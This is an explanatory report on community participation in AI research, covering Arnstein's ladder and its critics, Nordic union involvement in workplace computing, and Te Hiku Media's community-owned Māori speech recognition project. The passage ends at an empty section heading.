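# Community participation in AI research: what separates shared decision-making from tokenism

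## Arnstein's ladder and five questions to ask of any project

Community participation in AI research means that people an AI system will affect take some part in making it. They may be tenants, patients, welfare claimants or speakers of a minority language. Many belong to marginalised communities, which have little power over the institutions that affect them because of, for example, poverty, disability, racism or colonisation. Researchers, companies and public bodies now invite these people to take part often enough that *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) describes a "participatory turn" in AI.

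The word "participation" covers very different arrangements. In one project, residents meet with engineers before anyone has chosen a problem, and together they decide what the project is for and whether it needs AI. In another, a company shows residents a finished product and asks for their opinion. Both groups have participated, but only the first had a say in what the engineers would build.

### The eight rungs

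The usual vocabulary for telling such cases apart comes from American city planning. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), Sherry Arnstein wrote about three federal programmes of the 1960s. Urban renewal rebuilt city districts. The anti-poverty programme worked through local Community Action Agencies, under a rule that called for the "maximum feasible participation" of the poor. Model Cities paid city governments to plan the recovery of run-down neighbourhoods. Arnstein had been the chief adviser on citizen participation for Model Cities.

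Arnstein defined citizen participation as citizen power, meaning a redistribution of power that lets the "have-nots" join in setting goals, spending tax money and running programmes. Without that redistribution, she wrote, officials can claim to have considered all sides while only some sides benefit. She illustrated the point with a 1968 French student poster that conjugates the verb "participate" but replaces "they participate" with "they profit".

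Arnstein ranked eight kinds of participation from the least citizen power to the most, and grouped them into three bands.

| Rung | Band | An example from the 1960s |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | Non-participation | Residents sign for a neighbourhood centre that will cost $2 million a year, without learning that it will only refer them to the same old agencies across town. |
| 2. Therapy | Non-participation | A hospital doctor sends a sick baby home and the baby dies. The local anti-poverty board answers the father's complaint by inviting him to child-care sessions. |
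| 3. Informing | Tokenism | In Providence, an official explains in technical language why four of six playgrounds should go to the white half of a neighbourhood, and the residents give in. |
| 4. Consultation | Tokenism | In New Haven, officials call for a show of hands on a grant proposal that residents had no part in writing. |
| 5. Placation | Tokenism | Officials put a few hand-picked poor people on a board where the traditional elite hold most of the seats. |
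| 6. Partnership | Citizen power | Philadelphia residents rewrite the rules for their own involvement and win five of eleven seats on the policy committee. |
| 7. Delegated power | Citizen power | Residents of the Hill neighbourhood in New Haven hold eleven of 21 board seats and prepare the whole plan with their own staff. |
| 8. Citizen control | Citizen power | An elected board of poor Black farmers runs a ten-county marketing cooperative in Alabama on about $1 million of federal money. |

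The most important division here is between placation and partnership. Below partnership, people may hear, speak and advise, but officials keep the right to decide. Tokenism in this sense can still change decisions. In Denver, planners assumed that poor residents who paid high prices at local shops needed consumer education. The residents pointed out that those shopkeepers also gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, and the planners dropped the course and agreed to set up credit institutions instead. Arnstein presented this as an example of consultation that went well, but the residents had no assurance that the planners would listen.

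Above the line, neither side can change the ground rules alone. Only about fifteen of the first 75 Model Cities shared power with residents to any significant degree, and in all but one of those, negotiations started only after citizens made angry demands. Sharing power also cost money. The Philadelphia residents' council had a contract worth more than $20,000 a month, which it used to pay its leaders $7 a meeting and hire its own planners. Arnstein thought partnership worked best where a group could hire and fire its own experts and its leaders answered to an organised community.

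A citizens' veto gives less power than it appears to if someone else can overrule it. Arnstein described two models of delegated power. In the first, citizens hold a clear majority of the seats. In the second, citizens and officials work in separate, parallel groups, and the citizens can veto a plan if negotiation fails. She thought the second suited people too embittered with city hall to plan alongside it. The Philadelphia council, one rung lower, already had a kind of veto, since no plan could go forward until the council had reviewed it and settled any differences. But federal law gave the elected city government the final veto over every Model Cities plan, so Arnstein put none of those cities on the top rung. In Richmond, California, the city government agreed to a citizens' counter-veto, but the details were ambiguous and nobody had tried it yet.

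### What a single scale leaves out

Arnstein raised several of the obvious objections to her ladder herself. She wrote that neither the powerful nor the powerless are a single bloc, and that a real scale might have 150 rungs without sharp divisions between them. The same practice can also appear at any level, since an agency may hire poor residents for their skills or to buy them off. She also left out the causes that keep people on the lower rungs. These included racism and paternalism among the powerful and, among the powerless, the difficulty of organising a representative group when people have learned to expect nothing.

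Later critics objected to ranking participation by power at all. Tritter and McCallum (2006), in *The snakes and ladders of user involvement*, looked at patients and other users of health services in five countries. They argued that a scale based only on power ignores the different kinds of knowledge that patients and professionals bring. They also argued that taking part is itself the goal for some users, such as a patient who joins a hospital panel to be useful but has no wish to run the hospital.

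*A Literature Review of Arnstein's Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Varwell, 2022) covers half a century of arguments about the ladder, including one by Tritter and McCallum. Tritter and McCallum argued that the ladder's most important gap is problem framing, the decision about what a project is for, because users should help to frame problems as well as design solutions. They also complained that the ladder has no "snakes", the ways in which participation slides back, such as when it proves unsustainable or some participants tyrannise others. They wanted a "mosaic" of several ladders with bridges between them. Varwell replied that the top three rungs arguably already include the framing role, and noted that the mosaic came with neither a picture nor a method.

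The 1969 text supports the reply on framing. Its definition of participation includes setting goals, and the Philadelphia residents rewrote the city's account of their neighbourhood, which had been a list of problems, to include its strengths. Still, the critics have a practical point, because someone using the ladder to grade a project can count seats on a committee without asking who chose the committee's subject.

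The most useful criticism of the ladder for this report comes from the political scientist Fung. In *Varieties of Participation in Complex Governance* (2006), he granted that the ladder is a good corrective to naive enthusiasm but called it "obsolete and defective" as an analytic tool. His main complaint was that it measures how much influence people have while also assuming that more is better. He argued that the right amount depends on the problem, and that sometimes the public's proper role is to advise. He also thought that practice had moved on since 1969, with new ways to recruit participants and run discussions.

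In place of one scale Fung proposed three, which together make what he called a democracy cube:

- Who takes part. Most public meetings are open to all, and as a rule the wealthier and better educated turn up. Organisers can recruit from groups that tend to stay away, or draw names at random, which gives the most representative set of people.
- How participants communicate and decide. They may only listen, or state a preference, or go on to weigh options together and negotiate a decision.
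- What authority they have. At the low end participants learn something and influence nobody. Higher up they sway public opinion, then advise officials, then govern jointly with them, and at the far end their decision is the policy.

A typical public hearing is open to anyone, a few people speak while the rest listen, and officials treat what they hear as advice. Separating the scales matters because a project can change on one without changing on the others. For example, a company might recruit a representative panel, brief it well, and let it deliberate for weeks, but keep full control of the decision.

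Fung is closer to Arnstein, though, when the problem is injustice. Where existing arrangements exclude some people and serve others, Fung wrote, officials typically ignore bodies that only advise, so a reform that works by changing who decides needs direct authority. His example was Porto Alegre in Brazil, where from 1989 open assemblies took over decisions about the city's capital spending. The share of neighbourhoods with running water rose from 75 to 98 per cent and sewer coverage from 45 to 98 per cent, though other causes may have contributed. Poorer residents took part more than richer ones, presumably because the assemblies dealt with drains and housing. For marginalised communities, then, Fung's criticism mostly preserves the ladder's central claim, while adding that power is not the only thing to consider.

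### The stages of an AI project

An AI project has roughly five stages. Suppose a housing agency is worried about unpaid rent. In the first stage, framing, the agency decides what the project is for and whether to use AI. It could try to predict which tenants will fall behind, find out why they do, or skip AI and repair the boilers. If it chooses prediction, it then gathers data, here the payment records of past tenants. In training, engineers use these records to adjust a program, called the model, until its predictions fit what happened. In evaluation, they compare the model's predictions with records that weren't used in training, using a measure of success that someone has to choose. In deployment, housing officers start using the predictions in their work.

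Each choice in a project limits the ones that follow. Payment records show that a tenant paid late, but not that the boiler broke and the tenant spent the rent on electric heaters. The model therefore cannot learn about broken boilers, and testing it on more records of the same kind will not reveal the gap. Tenants who first hear of the system at deployment can improve the wording of the warning letter, but to account for broken boilers, somebody would have to reconsider how the problem was framed, collect different data and pay for the rest of the work again.

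Arnstein noticed the same trouble in attitude surveys, where people answered sincerely but from a range of options that someone else had set. Poor mothers kept telling interviewers that they most wanted small playgrounds. Most of them did not know what else they could have asked for, and Arnstein suspected that they would have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known that free health insurance was possible.

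In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) turned this into a question for AI projects, "what is on the table?" They also asked why participation is needed, who takes part, and in what form. For each question they described four modes, in which designers consult people, include them, collaborate with them, or leave them to own the process. Like Fung, they did not treat ownership as the right aim for every project. But the AI researchers and practitioners they interviewed reported that participants could often discuss how an organisation would deploy AI but not whether it would. Bondre, writing for the Technical University of Munich's institute for AI ethics, describes such consultation as an afterthought, in which communities comment on predetermined options.

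A community that joins a project late can still shape it. Birhane and colleagues drew up seventeen questions for people who plan participatory work, including whether participants can influence decisions from earlier phases, whether the team could collect its data again, and whether it would change its plans for evaluation. A community that joins at the testing stage with the power to send the team back to the beginning is better placed than one that attended the first meeting and heard nothing more. Many teams may be unable to start again, though, since the practitioners Delgado and colleagues interviewed were short of time and money for participation of any kind.

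### What participation is for

Organisers invite people to participate for different reasons, and the reason tends to determine how much influence those people have. Birhane and colleagues distinguished three purposes, which they said overlap in practice.

Improving the algorithm is the narrowest purpose of participation. Participants label or check data in roles the developers set in advance, often without seeing the whole system. One research team hired young people formerly involved with gangs to interpret Twitter posts from that world, since outsiders misread them. Such work may well improve the model, but it won't necessarily benefit the participants' community, because a more accurate system can also make surveillance more effective.

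A broader aim is to improve the process, through focus groups, user feedback and much of what is called co-design. Designers and participants can both benefit, and participants can argue to some extent about the product's goals. But the designers still set the limits, and participants don't get to discuss whether the product should exist.

In collective exploration, by contrast, a community's own needs shape the project, and its members can question or reject the tool. Birhane and colleagues prefer this kind of participation, but they acknowledge that it is slow and expensive, that its results are hard to measure, and that it fits poorly in a field where researchers value efficiency and novelty. They found few examples of it in AI.

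One of their cases, Masakhane, comes fairly close. In this online community for research on African languages, more than 400 people from over 20 countries worked on machine translation. They voted on agendas, moved freely between roles, and produced benchmarks for translating English into 39 African languages. But they did not control how their results were used, and companies with far more computing power could profit from them without supporting the community at all.

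Birhane and colleagues added two warnings. The first is that participation is a rather old technique of government. In the 1920s, British administrators in Africa ruled through local chiefs and claimed legitimacy from doing so. The second is that a private company's consultation cannot replace democratic politics. On matters such as the coercive enforcement of law, people are citizens with rights, and decision-makers must answer to them.

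In *Participation Is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2022), Sloane, Moss and colleagues went further in their suspicion. They warned of "participation-washing", as they had in the paper's first version in 2020, which means presenting a project as participatory to gain legitimacy or free labour without sharing decisions. They too sorted participation into three forms, but by what participants do.

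Participation as work is the least visible kind. Crowdworkers labelled the millions of photographs in ImageNet, a dataset that much image recognition is built on. Web users classify images when they pick out pictures to prove they are human, and drivers supply data for traffic predictions when they follow a map on their phones. Much of this work is unpaid, and people often do not know they are doing it. Sloane and colleagues asked companies to seek consent, let people opt out, and pay those who take part.

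Participation as consultation consists of short, occasional exercises such as workshops. It can be legitimate if organisers design it for the place and people involved, but it is only for show when experts hold a workshop because a permit requires one. Participation as justice means long partnerships that aim at the structural causes of harm. Sloane and colleagues doubted that companies could do this well, because companies profit from machine-learning products by expanding to new places at little extra cost, while a partnership has to start again in each place. A firm may consult one town carefully and then sell the system to fifty others without consulting them.

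Sloane and colleagues wanted to call unpaid data work participation, so that developers would have to admit what they owe the people who do it. Birhane and colleagues, by contrast, held that people must know they are participating in order to participate, and warned against confusing participation with labour. Both concerns are reasonable, since a company could ignore its data workers if it refuses the word, or present cheap labelling as community engagement if it adopts it. Asking whether the workers were paid and could refuse is more informative than deciding what to call their work.

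### Five working questions

Birhane and colleagues saw no consensus on minimum standards for judging participation in AI. The five working questions here draw on the literature above but are not an established test. A project can do well on one question and badly on another, and the answers do not add up to a score.

1. Who set the goal? This asks who decided what the project is for and whether AI should play any part in it. Arnstein put goal-setting into the definition of participation, Tritter and McCallum thought the ladder neglected it, and Birhane and colleagues ask whether participants can question the existence of the tool.

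2. When did the community join? This is the stage at which people came in, together with whether they could reopen what others had decided before. The second half comes from Birhane and colleagues. Arnstein had already warned that people who get their information late in the planning have little chance to influence it.

3. Did its input bind anyone? Input binds when those in charge of the project have to act on it and cannot merely take note. This is the line between placation and partnership on the ladder, and Fung's scale of authority.

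4. Who could halt the work? This concerns a right to stop, a formal power to suspend or end a project that those running it must obey. Its ancestors are the vetoes in Philadelphia and Richmond. It goes further than the freedom to withdraw, which Birhane and colleagues also ask about, because a person who withdraws leaves the project running. Whether communities ought to have such a power is a separate argument.

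5. Who owns and benefits from the result? This covers who holds the data and the finished system, who earns money from them, and whose life improves. The French poster made the complaint in 1968, Birhane and colleagues ask what participants own, and Sloane and colleagues point to Indigenous data sovereignty, a people's authority over how others collect, use and share data about them.

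## Nordic trade unions and workplace computers, 1970s and 1980s

Participatory design, a tradition in which people affected by a technology share in decisions about its design, grew out of an argument about factory computers. In the 1960s Kristen Nygaard and Ole-Johan Dahl, at the Norwegian Computing Center in Oslo, designed Simula, a programming language that firms could use to simulate their operations. From 1965 companies in Norway and Sweden used it to plan how people would work. In *How many basic choices do we really make?*, Nygaard recalled that the resulting plans affected what employees did, how fast they did it and whom they worked with, mostly for the worse.

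He wanted analysts to work out the best arrangement for management's objectives and the best one for the employees', and to show both answers to both sides. The managers who controlled the money did not take the idea seriously. Because he could not undo the invention of Simula, he approached the trade unions in 1967 and proposed that they build up their own expertise.

### The Iron and Metal Workers' project

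By the end of the 1960s, local branches of the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union were asking headquarters about the computer-controlled machines arriving in their workshops, but headquarters knew little more than they did. In 1970 the union's congress passed a resolution, quoted in *The Development of Computer Policies in Government, Political Parties, and Trade Unions* (Elgsaas and Hegna, 2009), that opposed systems that treated people as a programmable factor of production. Where management would not cooperate, the union was to make its own studies and demand that management consider them.

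The union then asked the state research council for money. No union had made such an application before, and the committee that handled it met in the offices of the engineering employers' association. The association tried to move the project from Nygaard's institute, whose researchers it considered radical, to the technical college in Trondheim. The union refused, and work began in January 1971. According to *The Trade Unions* (Nygaard and Bergo, 1975), the project was the first major research project in Norway that a union had run without employers taking part. Employers still let the researchers see the planning and data systems at four companies, which Nygaard attributed to the strength of Norwegian unions.

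The first research plan was conventional. The researchers would study the four companies' systems, ask union members what they wanted from them, look for possible changes, and write guidelines. The steering committee, the local branches and the union's national board all received the plan well in the spring of 1971. Over the summer, Nygaard grew uneasy because the plan would produce reports and two well-informed researchers, while the members would have learned little and had no practice in acting on it. Interviews were also of limited use when the members had not yet had a chance to find out what computers could do.

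So the researchers went back to the committee and asked to start again. They proposed defining the project's results as actions the union took because of it, locally or nationally, rather than as the project's reports. The researchers insisted on a vote, and the committee approved the definition unanimously.

The researchers first wrote a textbook on planning and data processing for trade unionists, finished in May 1972. From that summer, about 30 union members at each of the four companies met in groups of six to eight. They chose what to investigate, wrote much of the reports themselves, and presented them to the rest of the branch, which made important decisions by its usual procedures. The branch at Hydraulikk, in Brattvåg, drew up a programme of action on company policy. Members at the Kongsberg weapons factory evaluated a new control system. Those at an electrical firm in Oslo examined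 the organisation, its control systems and working conditions. The branch at a bicycle factory in Sandnes assessed plans for a new production building. About 120 people had helped write reports by the time the project ended in 1973.

By Nygaard's account, one of the four branches got its company to change a production control system in several important ways. That is a modest record if the aim was better software, but the new definition also counted a branch's plan for its own work as a result, so it is hard to call the project a failure. The main accounts also come from people who were involved, since Nygaard led the project and Elgsaas sat on its steering committee. What unions negotiated afterwards is stronger evidence of the project's importance.

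### What the technology agreements allowed

In 1974 the tyre maker Viking-Askim wanted a computer system to control production, and its union branch asked Nygaard for help in negotiating with the company. The company and the union branch signed what Elgsaas and Hegna call the world's first data agreement, which gave employees a right to information and to a part in designing, introducing and using such systems. Within a year the national confederation of trade unions, LO, and the employers' confederation, N.A.F., had agreed on a framework for the rest of private industry. The Working Environment Act of 1977 extended similar rights to every enterprise in Norway. It entitled workers to continuous information about planning and control systems, to a part in designing them, and to training.

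Elgsaas and Hegna describe that part of the Act as a direct result of the metalworkers' project. Bjerknes and Bratteteig (1994), in *User Participation*, instead trace the Act to a joint programme of experiments in industrial democracy that LO and the employers had run since the 1960s. Both may be partly right, because the Act also covered working hours, holidays and much else.

LO and N.A.F.'s *Basic Agreement of 1982* (1982) contains a later version of the national framework and spells out its terms.

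| Could workers... | Under the 1982 agreement |
|---|---|
| get information? | Yes. Management had to explain new systems in language a layperson could follow, early enough for shop stewards (the workers' elected representatives) to comment before a decision took effect. |
| choose their own specialists? | Yes. They could elect representatives for technology, whom the company had to train and who could see all documents on equipment and programs. |
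| bring in outside experts? | Only with management's consent. The company then paid, unless the two sides had agreed otherwise. |
| take part in design? | Yes, through their representatives, with compensation for lost earnings. The agreement merely recommended involving the people who would use a system. |
| negotiate? | Yes, over the company's rules for personal data and over a local technology agreement. If talks failed, they could take the matter to the national organisations. |
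| delay a system? | Not as such. Management had to hear them first, but the framework gave them no power to hold a system back while talks went on. |
| refuse a system? | No. They also could not strike while a collective agreement was in force. |

The company therefore had to follow a procedure. If it kept plans secret, LO could take the dispute to the Labour Court, but once managers had informed the stewards and listened to them, they could go ahead. On Arnstein's ladder this is consultation, though an unusual kind, because the workers could enforce their right to be consulted. One clause went somewhat further by requiring a company to define what a computer system was for and to discuss any other use with the stewards first. For example, a firm that installed a system to schedule machines could not start using it to time its workers without that discussion.

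The agreements spread fast. In 1980 Nygaard told a seminar in Christchurch that they covered 90 per cent of Norwegian workplaces, according to Papers Past's *Agreements on new technology ‘still few’*, a New Zealand newspaper report. Few unions in New Zealand had such agreements. Nygaard later counted about 2,000 "data shop stewards", the representatives elected to deal with computers. The arrangement has lasted. The 2022–2025 agreement between LO and Virke (2023), an employers' organisation, includes a framework on technological development and computer-based systems, and the 2026–2029 agreement of NITO, a union for engineers, has a chapter on technology in the enterprise.

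Elgsaas and Hegna thought computers came into Norwegian workplaces with so little conflict largely because of union involvement and the 1977 Act. Another possible explanation is that the unions asked for little that employers minded giving. The terms of the agreement are consistent with both explanations.

### DEMOS and UTOPIA

Researchers in Sweden and Denmark soon started similar projects. The Swedish one, DEMOS, began in 1975 and assumed that the conflict between workers and employers was permanent, so it proposed a model for negotiating over new computers. Lundin (2011), in *Designing Democracy*, finds a limit to negotiation in a research programme from 1980. Manufacturers had already built the machines by the time a union began bargaining, and these often left too little freedom to organise skilled work around them. Having a say in which system to buy did not help typesetters much if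 every system on the market turned them into typists.

UTOPIA was an attempt to get around this by designing the technology too. The Nordic Graphic Workers' Union, whose member unions represented about 120,000 printers, typographers and other skilled workers, started it in 1981 with researchers from Stockholm and Aarhus. Computers were then replacing the manual work of laying out newspaper pages, and in the United States and Britain the printing trades were close to disappearing. The union wanted tools for page make-up and image processing that would take skill to use and produce good newspapers.

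The researchers began by describing the work in formal diagrams. The graphic workers found these too abstract to discuss, so the group built a laboratory of mock-ups. They made a mouse out of wood and a laser printer out of cardboard, drew screens on large sheets of paper, and pinned up sequences of slides to show how a picture might be cropped. A typographer could then lay out a page on equipment that did not exist yet and point out what was wrong with it. Bjerknes and Bratteteig note that this "design-by-doing" let people demonstrate a craft without having to put it into words.

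The group used this work to write a specification for a newspaper system. Liber, a Swedish state-owned publisher and computer supplier, was developing such a system, called TIPS, and based its pilot version mainly on the specification. The Stockholm newspaper *Aftonbladet* tested the image-processing part in production. Liber ran short of capital before finishing a commercial product, and TIPS never came into regular use. The workers had helped to set the goal and describe the tool, but they did not own the company that had to pay for it.

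Unions also used UTOPIA's published requirements in bargaining, as a list of what to ask for when an employer bought a system from another supplier. Lundin cites an observer who found in 1990 that Swedish graphic workers had kept their occupations to a much greater extent than those in English-speaking countries. UTOPIA is unlikely to be the only reason, since Swedish unions were stronger to begin with. The researchers had also hoped for a "new Scandinavian model" of developing technology, but it did not appear, and they blamed a lack of cooperation between unions.

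A union can represent its members well and still leave out other workers. Computers also threatened the jobs of the newspaper's typists, who were women and keyed in articles that journalists had written on typewriters. Two researchers on the UTOPIA project argued that the typists could take over some of the graphic workers' tasks. Bjerknes and Bratteteig found little trace of this idea in the work agreements that UTOPIA approved, and concluded that the project had supported skilled men at the expense of women and the unskilled.

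### Where the influence came from

The metalworkers and printers had influence over workplace computers mostly because of the power they had won before computers arrived. About 80 per cent of Norwegian workers belonged to unions, and they elected shop stewards who could make commitments on behalf of the workforce, so management had somebody to reach a deal with. The unions also had allies in government. Labour was in power in Norway when the 1977 Act was drafted, and the member of parliament who steered it through had led a metalworkers' union branch. In Sweden, the Codetermination Act of 1976 gave employees a right to take part in company decisions. The Swedish parliament also set up the Center for Working Life, funded by a payroll tax on employers, and the center became a main funder and host of UTOPIA.

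Expertise mattered as much as law. Nygaard and the trade unionists he worked with decided early on not to teach members the courses that programmers and managers took, because those courses had management's aims built into them. They had to write their own account of computing, because none existed that started from secure jobs and decent working conditions.

The unions' influence rested on the workers' ability to strike. The Basic Agreement ruled out strikes only while a collective agreement was in force, which gave employers a good reason to keep signing. Still, Bjerknes and Bratteteig observed that every project inside a workplace had needed some cooperation from management, and that introducing a technology against management's will was very difficult.

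Most marginalised communities have few of these advantages. For example, a housing agency that plans to predict which tenants will fall behind with the rent already holds their payment records, so it can build the model without their cooperation. Nobody can sign an agreement for the tenants unless they have already formed an association. Their nearest equivalent to a strike is to withhold rent, and they could lose their homes for doing so. A community has more bargaining power when a project still needs something from it, such as recordings or labels.

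Laws or public funding conditions could give tenants some of what the unions won. Plain-language information, access to documents, paid time, training, hired experts, and limits on reusing a system for new purposes do not depend on an employment contract. The Philadelphia residents' council, for example, also had hired experts. Enforcing these rights would be difficult without an organisation to support tenants, as a confederation with lawyers and permanent staff supported each local union branch in Norway.

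### Workshops without bargaining

By the mid-1980s researchers were using methods from the union projects in other settings. Bjerknes and Bratteteig, who belonged to the tradition themselves, described this in 1994 as a move from politics to ethics. The first projects had tried to change laws and agreements, while later ones worked on a particular system with a particular group and relied on the individual designer to make the process democratic. Designers had no institution to turn to when conflicts arose. Workshops might reveal disagreements between managers and staff but could not resolve them, and if the organisation then declined to build what the participants had designed, their work had no practical effect.

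They also criticized their own Florence project, which ran from 1984 to 1987. They had helped nurses design a computer system for hospital wards, and the wards kept using it after the project ended. In that respect it did better than UTOPIA. But they judged that it had not supported workplace democracy, because it dealt with one profession's daily tasks and not with how the hospital was run. They wanted designers to combine local workshops with efforts to change rules across working life, as the metalworkers had done.

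UTOPIA's own researchers largely accepted the description. In *Co-operative Design* (2000), Bødker, Ehn and colleagues wrote that they had become "more of designers than of politicians". In a later project with the Danish labour inspectorate, they had sometimes worked happily with one group and lost sight of that group's position in the organisation. They admitted that a friendly atmosphere can easily hide a question of power.

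In their defence, they also recalled that in the early 1980s the unions were stronger than ever and the researchers talked about vetoes and agreements, yet the work did not become more rewarding. By 2000 the unions were weaker, but many firms had reorganised production in the direction the unions had wanted, with top management's support. The early projects had also been weak on design methods, so a union that got a say had no good way to work out what to ask for.

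Bjerknes and Bratteteig had already raised a more basic doubt about the old approach. They thought projects that stressed conflict were hard to distinguish in practice from those that stressed harmony, since both had to work with management. With high unemployment and many kinds of employment contract, "the workers" were no longer a single group that a researcher could side with.

These replies show that bargaining alone is not enough, but not that design methods can replace it. Managers supported participation in the 1990s, when it also raised productivity. If a change would benefit workers but cost the company money, a workshop gives managers no reason to agree to it. Bødker and colleagues pointed to one newer source of influence that did not depend on workplace bargaining. TCO, a Swedish confederation of white-collar unions, had started certifying computers and screens against its own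 environmental standards, and manufacturers found that the label helped sales. By 2000, more than 100 million people were using certified equipment, and most did not know that a trade union was behind the certification.

*Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) applies the tradition's principles to current AI systems. Its nearly fifty authors are mostly at Aarhus University and include Bødker. Citing later work by Bødker and Kyng, it agrees that hands-on design has to connect with wider political processes. It argues that training a foundation model, the large general-purpose model on which others build, costs too much for any community-based process to realistically take part. It therefore deals mainly with systems that people adapt from such models for a particular use.

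Elmqvist and colleagues illustrate the approach with five cases, from schools, creative work, online knowledge, farming and manufacturing. Each case was already familiar to one of them and already had some participatory element, so the cases cannot show how often participation works, and the researchers do not claim that they do. None comes from healthcare, finance or government services, where people often have the least choice about whether a system is used on them.

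In the school case, high-school teachers of pupils' first language worked with researchers over several months. They chose topics in that subject for AI tools to serve, and designed classroom activities and new features together. In one activity, pupils labelled the sentiment of sentences from Hans Christian Andersen's fairy tales and used the labels to adapt a language model. The project pooled labels from several classrooms to train stronger models for those classrooms to use. Teachers at other schools could change the activities to suit themselves.

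So the teachers had a real say over the tools, the labels and their own lessons. The project began because pupils were already using commercial AI products that many teachers felt were changing their subjects beyond their control, but it gave teachers no power over those products or the companies that make them. Elmqvist and colleagues ask who should govern foundation models but do not answer the question. The graphic workers started UTOPIA because of a very similar problem, having found that the most important decisions had been made before they could begin to bargain.

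## Māori speech recognition: a community that owns the project

Te Hiku Media, a radio station in the far north of New Zealand, builds software that transcribes spoken Māori. The station is in Kaitāia, a small town with high poverty and a large Māori population, and belongs jointly to five *iwi*, or tribes: Ngāti Kurī, Te Aupōuri, Ngāi Takoto, Te Rarawa and Ngāti Kahu. Te Hiku started its own project, hired engineers and kept the result, whereas the Nordic graphic workers depended on a publisher to finish the newspaper system they had designed.

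### Why a radio station wanted speech recognition

The station exists because the Māori language, *te reo Māori*, nearly died out. In 1867 the colonial government required schools to teach Māori children only in English, and schools later shamed and beat pupils who spoke Māori. When Māori families later moved to the cities, the share of Māori who spoke the language fell from 90 to 12 per cent within a generation, according to the Pulitzer Center's *A New Vision of Artificial Intelligence for the People* (2022). The government made Māori an official language in 1987 and began funding tribal radio stations three years later.

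Te Hiku started in December 1990 and built an archive of elders, meetings and ceremonies. Its own history, *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (Te Hiku Media, 2022), traces its move into technology to two resolutions that elders and other native speakers passed at a meeting in May 2013. They confirmed the station's purpose as passing the living language, in particular the Māori of the Far North, from one generation to the next. About 84 per cent of the five tribes' members live elsewhere, so an online archive could reach many people whom a local transmitter could not.

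The tribes allowed the station's chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, to put the archive online. Jones and Keoni Mahelona, a Native Hawaiian who became the station's head of technology, did not want to use YouTube or Facebook, because uploading recordings there gives the companies rights over them. Te Hiku launched its own platform in 2014.

In 2016 Jones began a project to interview native speakers in their nineties and show a transcript beside each interview, so that learners could look up words as they listened. Few people knew the language well enough to write the transcripts, and the work was slow, so Mahelona looked into speech recognition. In a later talk, *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages* (2022), Mahelona said the system was built in-house because big technology companies saw no economic opportunity in the language yet.

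The elders had settled the purpose three years earlier, and the station's managers chose AI as a way to achieve it. It is rarely this clear who set an AI project's goal.

### Ten days of recordings

A program learns to transcribe a language from recordings paired with the correct text. Te Hiku had thousands of hours of audio but little matching text, and only a few experts could transcribe more. Many learners found it easier to read a Māori sentence aloud than to make out the same words in a recording. Te Hiku therefore prepared sentences that together covered the sounds of the language and asked people to record themselves reading them, so nobody had to transcribe the recordings.

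In 2018, with a grant from a government fund, the team contacted every Māori community group it could find, including dance troupes and canoe-racing teams, and offered $5,000 to the group that sent in the most recordings. Within ten days, about 2,500 people had made some 200,000 recordings, totaling 310 hours of speech. Te Mihinga Komene, an educator who recorded 4,000 phrases, told the Pulitzer Center that Te Hiku had promised to look after the recordings as a guardian while the speakers kept ownership, and that this mattered to people.

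The reading was what Sloane and colleagues call participation as work, and probably few of the readers earned anything from it. A technology company could have run the same competition, though perhaps less successfully. Caleb Moses, a Māori data scientist who joined the project after reading about it on social media, thought only a Māori organisation could have done it. More importantly, a company would have kept the recordings for its own use.

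### Who trains the program and who approves it

The team used the new recordings to adapt an open-source model from the Mozilla Foundation, and the first version was 86 per cent accurate. Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak* names Dragonfly Data Science, a local technology company, as Te Hiku's partner on Kaituhi, the transcription tool that came out of the project. Leoni, Steven and colleagues (2024), who work at the station, report in *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* that by 2024 Te Hiku had 11 people working on data science, nine of them Indigenous.

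The training material had meanwhile grown from about 400 hours to 5,000, and the archive now supplied much of the data the station worked with. Language specialists transcribe and check each recording before it goes into a training set. They can leave out knowledge that the tribes do not share openly, and choose older native speakers when the aim is a voice for learners to imitate.

Engineers usually judge such a program by its word error rate. For a test passage of N words,

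word error rate = (S + D + I) / N,

where S is the number of words the program got wrong, D the number it left out and I the number it added. Over successive versions, Te Hiku's rate fell from 27 to 10 per cent.

Outsiders most often quote an accuracy of 92 per cent. Lee gave this figure in *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, on the blog of the chip maker Nvidia, whose software Te Hiku uses. Telkom University's *Māori text to speech model spurns big tech's values* (2026), a republished *IEEE Spectrum* article, repeats it and adds 82 per cent for bilingual speech. If accuracy here means 100 per cent minus the word error rate, the 92 per cent roughly agrees with the 10 per cent error rate that Leoni and colleagues reported. They measured it on sentences their own staff had chosen and labelled, so it is good evidence that the program improved but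 weak evidence of how it compares with a rival's. The 86 per cent accuracy given for the first version probably comes from a different test, since an error rate of 27 per cent would correspond to an accuracy of 73 per cent.

A lower error rate is not enough for Te Hiku to release a new version. In one case, the program kept losing the second speaker in a conversation. Staff made a test set from an hour of radio news, and engineers trained a new version on clips that joined different voices. The error rate fell, but the language specialists noticed that the new version garbled the dialect of the Far North. Native speakers there often pronounce *wh* as *h*, although they still spell it *wh*. Earlier versions had handled this, but the new one turned *whakamua*, "forward", into *haka mua*, which makes no sense.

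The specialists would not accept this fault, and the version was not released. They were prepared to accept a second new fault, a confusion between *ko* and *kua* at the start of a sentence, because either word could be grammatical. The team suspected that 930 extra hours of English had led the program to write every *h* sound as *h*. Engineers added about 90 hours from the public recordings, which contained many regional accents, and more than 500 hours of artificial bilingual speech. This fixed the problem and lowered the error rate further.

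So two or three language specialists could hold up a release that scored better on the engineers' measure. Their judgment was binding, a power the shop stewards did not have under the Norwegian agreements. But the specialists exercised it as employees, and only over one version of a program. The wider community exercises its authority through the five tribes and the trustees who represent them.

Those tribes do not pay for everything. Mahelona put the total funding at $15 million in 2022. The largest project, a language platform called Papa Reo, has seven years of government science funding from 2020, according to the public broadcaster RNZ. It was the only project outside a university funded in that round. Te Hiku can end the work whenever it wants, but the government could make it very hard to continue by not renewing the grant. Arnstein's example of full citizen control, the farmers' cooperative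 in Alabama, also depended on federal money.

### The guardianship licence

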